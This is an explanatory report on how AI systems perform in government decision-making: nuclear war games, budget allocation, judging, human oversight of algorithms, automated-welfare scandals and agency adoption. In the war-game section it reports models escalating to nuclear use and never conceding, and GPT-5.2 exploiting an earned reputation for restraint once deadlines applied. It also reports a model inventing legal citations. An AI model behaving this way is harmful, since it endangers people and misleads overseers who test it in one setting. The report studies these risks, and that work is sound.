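Researchers have also used war games to study how language models act against an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which came out in February, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. In each turn, both players went through the same steps without seeing the other's choice:

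1. The model assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 made an already extreme choice, and a random accident built into the game pushed it to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

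The rules of the game explain part of these rates. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so the models had a strong reason to escalate. People playing by the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons often. Payne had no human players, so we can't tell from these games whether the models were more reckless than a president and a general would have been.

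*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests another reason for the escalation. The strategic writing that models learn from is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that never become training data. If this explanation is right, a model could know everything published about nuclear strategy and still have a distorted picture of how leaders make these decisions.

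GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline, and this change is more informative than the overall rate of nuclear use. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games against them. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and twice Gemini cited that reputation just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. A ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have called it cautious. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain some of the change, and there were only 21 games.

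*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, asked single questions instead of running games. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on whether to escalate a crisis. It varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. With no territory to win, the models were much more restrained. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

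The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between runs. A model that recommends a conventional threat to a minister might recommend doing nothing if she asked again. If she asks only once, she sees one confident answer and has no reason to suspect that another was almost as likely.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may be sensible, since North Korea's position differs from France's, or it may reflect what newspapers write about North Korea. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show which explanation is right. Jensen and colleagues do not recommend using any of these models for nuclear decisions. They expect models to affect such decisions anyway, by shaping the assessments and options that reach a leader.

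They also cite an earlier war game about a conflict between the United States and China, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That game included people, but it used older models and had no nuclear options.

### Dividing a budget

In a May 2026 study, *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model divided each budget six times, producing 48 allocations. The table compares the models' average shares with the approximate shares in real European budgets. The last column shows the share each area would get if a model split the money evenly over all 72 lines of the form it had to fill in.

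| Area | Average of the four models | Real budgets | Even split over the 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% | 7% |
| Health | 19% | 25–30% | 15% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% | 10% |
| Housing | 8–9% | 1–3% | 10% |
| Children and family | 6% | 8–10% | 8% |

The models' pension figure looks far too low. On average, they would give pensioners about $60 billion of the study's $390 billion budget for Spain, while Spain's actual share would come to at least $156 billion. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, where housing gets more attention than pensions.

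The design of the test offers a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Only five of the 72 budget lines were for pensions, while seven were for housing, and the models gave housing close to what it would get if the money were split evenly across the lines. The models also had to fund education, which is not among the real shares the study lists, so they had less left for everything else. The instructions for Spain mentioned its housing crisis and youth unemployment, which gave the models a reason to spend more on both. But even if education and other extra items took 30% of the money, giving pensions their real share of the rest would still leave them with about 30% of the total, twice what the models gave them.

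A budget that differs from the real one isn't necessarily worse, and perhaps Spain should spend more on housing. But most of its pension spending is promised to people who have already retired, and a finance minister can't break those promises just because the money might be better used elsewhere. A useful budget adviser would have to start from existing commitments and suggest small changes, which the models were not asked to do.

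The differences between the models are more troubling for a government that wants to delegate. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6% of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion. If a ministry let a model set the shares, its choice of supplier would be one of its largest political decisions. Even a single model, DeepSeek, gave Spanish health care anywhere from 7% to 24% depending on the run. All four models are now old, and newer ones might agree more closely, but agreement would not show that the priorities were right.

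### Judging presidents and explaining laws

Chatbots agreed much more in a study of past decisions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate, from −5 to +5, the effect of 40 actions by US presidents from Obama to Trump's second term on the American population over 50 years. The chatbots also judged 15 possible reforms. The study asked these questions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026 and collected 16,500 judgments.

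When two different configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only about 4% of the time. The configurations disagreed most about presidents' reshaping of the federal courts, which received every score from −5 to +5. All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores from +2.65 for Obama's actions to −2.95 for those of Trump's second term.

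Supporters of Trump's policies would say this shows a shared political leaning, and the study can't rule that out. Three of the five configurations came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 5 helped choose the actions. Vasilyev did not test whether a president's name affects the score, and writes that "robustness is not correctness". Models with similar training can share mistakes, so a cabinet that takes their agreement as confirmation may become more confident without being better informed.

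The study also found three changes in the chatbots that users would barely have noticed. On five days in mid-September, for example, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral, with no notice on the screen. It rated 8% of actions at one setting and 14% at another as having no lasting effect, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. An official who uses an ordinary chatbot may get different advice in March and April because the company changed something in between. A government could reduce this risk by contracting for a fixed version of a model.

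For *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six AI models 15 proposed Romanian laws and asked each model to write the official memorandum justifying each one. Another AI model scored how closely each answer matched the real memorandum. The best three models, GPT-5-chat, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored about 4.6 out of 5. The other three, all versions of Meta's Llama, scored between 3.75 and 4.

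The models did best on laws that put European Union rules into effect, which follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on politically unusual ones, such as a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution. For these, they gave plausible but general reasons because they lacked information about the local politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave the right kind of argument but supported it with invented article numbers or wrong dates, errors that a busy legislator could easily miss.

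These scores measure how well a model guesses the government's stated reasons for a law, not whether those reasons are the real ones or whether the law is a good idea. If a minister proposes a law to reward a donor, the memorandum will probably mention economic growth, and a model that mentions economic growth will score well. The scoring model also tended to give longer answers higher scores, and the three top-scoring models wrote the longest answers. The study is better evidence that AI can draft a ministry's paperwork than that it can advise a parliament on how to vote.

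### How an AI judge differs from human judges

Courts allow a clearer comparison with humans because researchers can give a judge and a model the same case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case, an invented appeal in an international war crimes trial, came in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's ruling either followed precedent or departed from it.

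Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had behaved the same way, while the federal judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges by changing its instructions, with little success.

A government can't use this result to say whether GPT-4o or the judges were more accurate until it decides how strictly judges should follow legal rules. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* connects these experiments to an old dispute between formalists, who think judges follow legal rules strictly, and realists, who think considerations such as fairness and sympathy also influence them. A legislature that wants the same rule for everyone could prefer GPT-4o, because a defendant's charm shouldn't change how the law applies, while someone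 who thinks judges should soften a rule when it would cause injustice could prefer the judges.

The experiment used a single case and a model from 2024. A current model may respond differently, especially if its instructions describe when a judge may depart from precedent. But matching human judges is a questionable goal, because a model that did so perfectly would also copy their tendency to favor sympathetic parties.

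### Which decisions the evidence reaches

The evidence is most useful for single cases that depend on a forecast, such as whether to order an evacuation. Much of that decision is a prediction that proves right or wrong within days. The forecasting tournaments make it plausible that a good system would predict better than a duty officer, and the town can check by running the two side by side. The evidence is less useful for single cases that depend on interpreting the law. Different things influenced GPT-4o and the federal judges, and people who disagree about mercy will disagree about whether that difference would improve a court.

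There is much less evidence on how well AI systems judge general rules, such as a formula for which riverside owners can sell their houses to the town. The council would need to know how owners and builders would respond to the formula, and forecasting tournaments don't test that. It would also have to weigh the owners' interests against the taxpayers', and the Spanish and German budgets suggest that the weights would depend heavily on which model it bought. The council can mostly avoid this problem by setting the weights itself, and it can test the formula on one street before applying it to the whole town.

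None of these studies shows that an AI system would set national strategy better than ministers do. The nuclear simulations come closest to testing this, but they have no correct answers to score the models against, and the models' choices changed with the deadline or the country they were advising. The studies don't show that ministers would do better either, because nobody has scored ministers on these questions. A government that handed over its nuclear or foreign policy today would not know whether its decisions would improve.

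## Whether officials catch a system's mistakes

Governments usually answer doubts about an AI system's judgement by promising that an official can overrule it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes this a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, override it and stop it. The requirement was due to apply to uses such as courts and schools from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027.

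*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve every output without reading it. Others require that officials be free to reject the machine's advice, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the required oversight, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't.

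People who check a machine's advice can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Underreliance is the tendency to reject correct advice. On the night of the flood, a duty officer shows automation bias if she stays in bed because the system has issued no warning, even though residents are phoning about water in the street. She shows underreliance if she cancels a correct evacuation order because the last two were unnecessary. Training her to be more suspicious of the system may reduce automation bias but increase underreliance.

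### When review adds mistakes

Suppose an AI system decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and gets 3% of them wrong. Officials review every decision. They correct 40% of the system's errors, but they also overturn 2% of its correct decisions.

- The system makes 3,000 errors, and the officials correct 1,200 of them.
- It makes 97,000 correct decisions, and the officials overturn 1,940 of them.
- The number of errors after review is 3,000 − 1,200 + 1,940 = 3,740.

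Review has added 740 errors, because the officials had far more chances to spoil a right decision than to fix a wrong one. It reduces errors only if:

Share of errors corrected × system's error rate > share of correct decisions overturned × (1 − system's error rate)

Here the left side is 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012 and the right side is 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.0194. With a 3% error rate, officials have to be more than 32 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one for the left side to be larger, and these officials are only 20 times as likely.

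The same officials would help with a worse system. If it got 10% of claims wrong, they would cut the errors from 10,000 to 7,800. They stop helping once the system's error rate falls below about 4.8%. A review that worked in the first year can therefore start to add errors as the supplier improves the software, and the agency won't notice unless it measures both of the officials' rates.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose the system's errors are all wrongful refusals and the officials' errors are all payments to people who don't qualify. Review is still worth having if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, and many people would say it does far more.

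### People and AI deciding together

Experiments on other kinds of work show that losses of this sort are common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

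Whether people with an AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone depended heavily on which was better to begin with. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, the AI alone was right about which hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

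If a government delegates only where AI decides better, an official who can overrule the system is likely to lose part of the improvement. She is most likely to improve decisions where the system is weaker than she is, but those are the decisions the government doesn't want to delegate.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI, found the same pattern in 420 papers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself.

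Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, while the update found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. These findings could both be true. If the advice is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more often will raise their average score, but it may also make the remaining errors harder to catch.

### Judges given risk scores

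Judges seem prone to ignoring automated advice, the opposite of automation bias. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge often ignored the formula's advice, which was sensible because the formula did worse than the judge. But *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025) points out that the trial covered only one judge.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a larger group of bail judges and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the worse ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. A court could use records of past overrides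 to decide which judges should have the power to override.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in these studies that judges relied on the scores too much. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentences faded over time. But the economist Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations, and found that advice to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear from a release that goes wrong if an algorithm recommended it.

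Green worries that an agency can buy a bad algorithm and then blame the official who was supposed to catch its errors, even though she had no part in choosing it. If she can also blame the algorithm, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible.

### Caseworkers, doctors and language models

Officials may find a language model's answer harder to reject than a numerical risk score because the answer comes with reasons. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food stamps but don't decide their claims. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of a set of difficult questions right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, which the researchers had set to be right between 53% and 100% of the time.

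Caseworkers both rejected good advice and followed bad advice. With chatbots that were at least 96% accurate, they scored only about 76%, because they rejected so many correct suggestions. Wrong advice cut their accuracy by about two-thirds on easy questions, which most would have answered correctly alone. They followed roughly 70% of suggestions regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, and their beliefs about its accuracy were almost unrelated to how accurate it was. More than a third failed a check of whether they were reading carefully, so inattention may explain some of these results, but it would also be a problem in a busy benefits office.

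Citations, a popular safeguard, can make errors harder to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised 46 doctors' accuracy on medical questions from 71% to 83%. When doctors had been right on their own and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if it came without a citation, but only 35% of the time if it came with one. Citations also made doctors much more willing to accept correct advice. A ministry that requires its AI system to cite sources should therefore check whether officials open them.

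Public officials don't always defer to machines more than to people. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* tested 1,345 civil servants for automation bias and found no evidence that they were more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. An earlier test found that citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually careful.

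Officials can also like a tool that does not help them. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested their language model with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. The model suggested questions to ask the worker and the employer. The officials rated it highly, and they did better work with it than the agency had done in the past. But colleagues who handled cases without the model in the same test worked just as well and as fast. Without this control group, the agency would have credited the model with an improvement it had not caused.

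The largest trial so far had a better result. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann tested JudgeGPT, an assistant that combined GPT-4 with a library of Pakistani judgments and laws. They randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive the assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. With suitable training, the assistant raised the number of cases judges resolved by 6.3% with no obvious drop in quality, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). This is good evidence that AI can help overloaded courts, but weaker evidence that judges catch its mistakes, because quality could have held steady if the assistant made few serious ones.

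### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and MiDAS

The worst known failures of automated government came before today's language models. Each began with a rule that treated ordinary people as cheats.

| Case | Rule that failed | People harmed | How long it ran | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Assume a person earned the same amount every fortnight of the year | About 400,000 or more | July 2015 to November 2019 | A case in the Federal Court |
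| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Demand a whole year's benefit back over a small gap in the paperwork | At least 26,000 parents | About 2005 to 2019 | Journalists and members of parliament, then a change of mind by the top administrative court |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Treat mismatched records or an unanswered questionnaire as fraud | More than 20,000 | October 2013 to 2015 | A federal lawsuit |

Robodebt was a scheme to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The tax office's records showed A$13,000 for the year. The scheme averaged this over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$500 even in the fortnights when she truthfully reported no income. People in her position received debt notices and had to prove them wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years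 old.

Counts of the victims differ. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reported that the government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people, some of whom presumably never paid. In a statement, the Prime Minister of Australia said there were more than 500,000 victims.

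The software calculated correctly, but the rule it applied had no basis in law, and managers were at fault for keeping it. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal, The New Daily reported. An official who checked each notice against the rule would have approved nearly all of them.

In the Netherlands, officials were involved throughout. A parent who received €12,000 for childcare and couldn't document €200 of her own share of the fees could have to repay all of it. From 2013 a risk-scoring program helped choose which parents to investigate, and it treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. That was a fault in the software, or at least in the factors officials had chosen for it. But the demands for repayment came from the tax authority's harsh reading of the law. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of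 parents in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry then called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Michigan's system, MiDAS, came closest to having decision authority. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, sent a questionnaire about any mismatch, and could make a finding of fraud without an official. Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency posted it to online accounts they no longer used. Magesh and colleagues report that the state falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. The state stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to review old cases.

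A wider review by the state that year found that 85% of about 40,000 automatic fraud findings were wrong. It also found that 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an official had played some part were wrong. The officials may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped, but their involvement plainly didn't make the process safe.

Newer AI would avoid some of these errors. A current language model could read the student's payslips and notice that she had worked for only half the year. But a newer model wouldn't help if managers told it to apply a bad rule or asked it a careless question. US officials gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Tech Policy Press' *A judicial wakeup call on government by AI*, ChatGPT flagged a grant to a whaling museum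 that wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive and impactful experience".

### Reviews and appeals that have worked

The best evidence for human review comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills studied an American county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In a trial with 4,681 observations, the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen families and were free to ignore it. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

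The score summarised a family's history but left out what the caller had just reported, which the teams knew. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to discuss how the family's circumstances had changed. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score would have done alone, though they could not test this directly because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from letting the score decide. The trial is a strong counterexample to the claim that human oversight never works, but few reviewers can discuss each case with five colleagues and draw on information that the system lacks.

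Agencies can also change what the reviewer sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether statements were true with different kinds of help from an AI system. When they saw only the evidence it had found, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on statements the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had misjudged. No other kind of help raised accuracy on the first group without lowering it on the second. A benefits official could likewise see the payslips and the relevant rule before learning what the system had decided.

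Reviewing fewer cases can help too. Suppose the benefits system could identify its 10,000 least certain decisions, and these contained 2,000 of its 3,000 errors. The same officials would correct 800 errors and overturn 160 correct decisions, leaving 2,360 errors instead of 3,740. This assumes they are just as good at hard cases, which is doubtful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI system's suggestions on questions it was unsure about adopted wrong suggestions 61% of the time. They still did no worse on those questions than people without suggestions, so the advice mostly failed to help them.

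Green would make agencies prove that their form of review works before they use an algorithm, and then get public approval. For a fairly simple test, an agency could give its officials a few thousand old cases with known answers, count how many of the system's errors they correct and how many of its right decisions they change to wrong ones, and put both rates into the formula. If review fails the test, the agency can improve the review or the system. It may also keep reviewers for another reason, such as to take over when the system breaks down, but then it shouldn't claim that they make its decisions more accurate.

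Appeals have worked better for correcting individual decisions than for changing the rules behind them. Australian tribunals struck down income averaging many times while Robodebt was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government did not appeal those decisions to a higher court, so it could keep sending the same notices to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the averaging continued for almost three more years. It ended when a legal aid service brought a test case in the Federal Court. A class action then led to a A$1.2 billion settlement, and the government cancelled the remaining debts.

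People outside the agencies brought the cases that ended Robodebt and MiDAS, and they challenged the method itself. Both cases took years, partly because each claimant saw only her own letter. A tribunal could find a faulty method much sooner if the agency had to publish how many appeals succeed and why, and if repeated losses by the agency on the same ground suspended the rule for everyone until a higher court decided the issue.

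## Why governments adopt AI whether or not decisions improve

An agency can gain from an AI system even if the system decides no better than its staff. The system may cost less or work faster, and it may make a minister look modern. These gains usually appear within a year. Mistakes in a rule or a benefit decision can take much longer to discover, and they mostly harm people outside the agency. A government may therefore want to hand a decision to an AI system even when its citizens would be better off if officials kept making it.

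### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

The US Department of Transportation writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. In December 2025 more than 100 of its employees watched a demonstration of how Google's AI model Gemini could draft such rules. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, according to ProPublica, the investigative news organisation that revealed the department's plan to use Gemini in January 2026. When the presenter gave Gemini a topic from the audience, it produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule to the public, but one employee remembered that it lacked the text of the regulation itself.

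The 80% to 90% figure could be accurate as a share of the pages but overstate the share of the work. If ten pages of a 300-page notice contain the binding rule, a model that writes the other 290 has produced 97% of the document, but staff may still have to make the hardest decisions.

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a goal of going from an idea for a rule to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini. According to notes of the meeting, he also said that the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, just one that was "good enough," and that it was "flooding the zone."

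"Good enough" can be a sensible standard, because a decent safety rule this year may save more lives than an excellent one in five years. But someone then has to decide which mistakes are acceptable in a decent rule, and Zerzan's reported remarks were about speed and volume, not that decision.

Staff objected that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and past court cases, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. The staff spoke anonymously and may have feared for their jobs, but Horton had already left.

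The department had used AI to draft at least one aviation rule by January but had not published it. It is still unclear how many rules Gemini has drafted since. In August, the department was using AI agents to sort public comments and detect whether they were favourable, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a similar tool.

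The Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy, dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. The published copy leaves the effective date blank. The policy is a clear improvement on a plan in which staff would mainly proofread, but its value depends on whether that employee has time to do more than proofread.

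### Fewer staff, lower costs and faster drafts

The department may be short of such employees. It had 57,000 staff when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by the time of ProPublica's report it had lost nearly 4,000 of them, including more than 100 lawyers. Staff cuts make AI more attractive, but they also remove the people who could check its work.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and would let them run alone only on networks that the agency monitors continuously. Those are good protections against an intruder, but they would do little to catch an agent that stays within its permissions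 and refuses a farmer's loan for a bad reason.

Taxpayers may reasonably prefer a cheaper system that decides equally well. Whether the savings improve decisions depends on how the agency uses them. An official at the State Department estimated that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week, or roughly 5% of a 40-hour week. An office of 100 people could spend those hours on its most difficult cases. It could instead cut five jobs and have no more time per case than before.

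Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, proposes that agencies treat language models like diligent junior staff, whose work a senior person always reviews (*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Harvard Journal on Legislation, 2026). An agency could then use AI to write only as many drafts as its staff can properly review. If a rule writer needs two weeks to check a long draft, she can check about 25 a year, whether Gemini takes 20 minutes or a whole day to write each one.

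Ascher would also keep AI away from tasks where checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a planned rule fits one court decision, but confirming that it fits every relevant decision means doing the research again. Sorting public comments is a harder case. An agency that misses an important objection can lose in court, and it can be sure the model missed nothing only by reading all the comments. It could instead test the model on comments from old rules, or check whether the model's summary includes a sample of objections that staff consider important.

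Ascher therefore recommends "extreme skepticism" towards any plan to automate most of the work on a rule. This conclusion depends partly on how often models make mistakes, and Ascher calls the analysis provisional. A more accurate model would leave fewer errors to find, but it would still tend to produce what the prompt's author wants, which is a problem if an agency has decided what it wants before using the model.

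Agencies may soon have little choice about using AI to read public comments, because people are using it to write them. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes a Southern California proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. The region's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against the rule and then rejected it. The comments may not have caused the rejection, but no small office can read that many carefully. An agency in this position might adopt AI just to keep up.

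### DOGE's plan to remove 100,000 rules

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led in early 2025. A DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025 proposed that an AI tool analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and pick roughly 100,000 for removal by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, which carries part of The Washington Post's report, repeats the plan's claims that the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks and written all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each agency would need less than four weeks to make its own list of rules to delete, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*.

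FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* uses documents obtained by the legal group Democracy Forward to describe the instructions for a tool that marked each housing rule "keep, delete, or partial delete". Lawyers would review the tool's suggestions, and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet. Silence counted as agreement, so inside the department the tool's suggestion worked more like a default decision than like advice. The government would still have had to follow the legal procedure for repealing a rule.

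Reviewing 1,083 sections in ten working days means more than 100 a day. A housing lawyer who accepts a deletion can move on to the next line, while one who objects has to research and write a defence of the rule. Even if both choices are equally likely to be right, a tired lawyer will tend to accept the deletion.

DOGE promised to cut the time needed to make rules by at least 90%. Its presentation estimated that staff spend 36 hours on more than 100,000 public comments and that its AI tool would need 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for urgent rules. If so, DOGE underestimated how long the work takes staff, and the tool could have saved even more time than DOGE claimed.

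Three housing employees told The Washington Post that an AI tool had reviewed at least hundreds of lines of regulations. The documents don't show whether the department changed any rule as a result. The target of 100,000 rested on an estimate of how many rules the law no longer required, and that estimate was made before anyone had reviewed most of the rules. A tool that found good reasons to keep 80% of the rules would have failed by DOGE's measure.

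### Reputation, blame and control

Some governments use AI to look honest or modern. Albania's prime minister promised tenders free of corruption, and the UAE assesses ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI. The Transportation Department's general counsel called the department the "point of the spear", but an administration technology official told ProPublica, "I think it's very much a marketing thing." A reputation for honesty reflects the quality of decisions if outsiders can see whether bribery has fallen. But a reputation for modernity comes mostly from announcing the system, so a minister can gain it before the system makes any decisions.

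Officials may also want someone or something else to blame. Shifting blame can improve decisions if fear of criticism was making officials too harsh, as it may have done with the bail judges in Albright's study. More often, an official who can blame the software has less reason to check it.

Poor records make it easier to avoid blame. The Transportation Department's policy is to delete prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first move any official records into a separate system. According to Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, the National Archives has advised agencies that they don't have to follow recordkeeping rules when they use AI for "personal convenience." Suppose a rule writer asks Gemini which braking test to drop, then writes up its answer in her own words. If she treats the exchange as a personal convenience, an accident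 investigator may find no trace of it two years later.

Leaders can also use AI to watch their own officials. Skerry cites a report that DOGE used AI to look for hostility to Trump in at least one agency's communications. Elected leaders are entitled to have officials carry out lawful policies, and officials sometimes obstruct them. Monitoring might reduce this obstruction, but it also discourages an engineer who knows a new rule is unsafe from saying so in an email.

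The same technology extends the government's control to people outside it. The housing department planned to start using AI at the end of September 2026 to analyse every payment its grant recipients make, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). The tool might catch fraud that auditors don't have time to find. Housing and technology experts worried that the department would use it for political ends and that small organisations would suffer. A good test would measure how much fraud the tool finds and how many honest groups it delays, and check whether the burden falls on groups the administration dislikes.

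### What suppliers want

AI companies profit when governments depend on their products, whether or not the products improve decisions. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would offer their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year and that Google would charge 47 cents for Gemini. At such prices, agencies don't have to prove that the products are worth buying, and staff may have built their work around them by the time prices rise.

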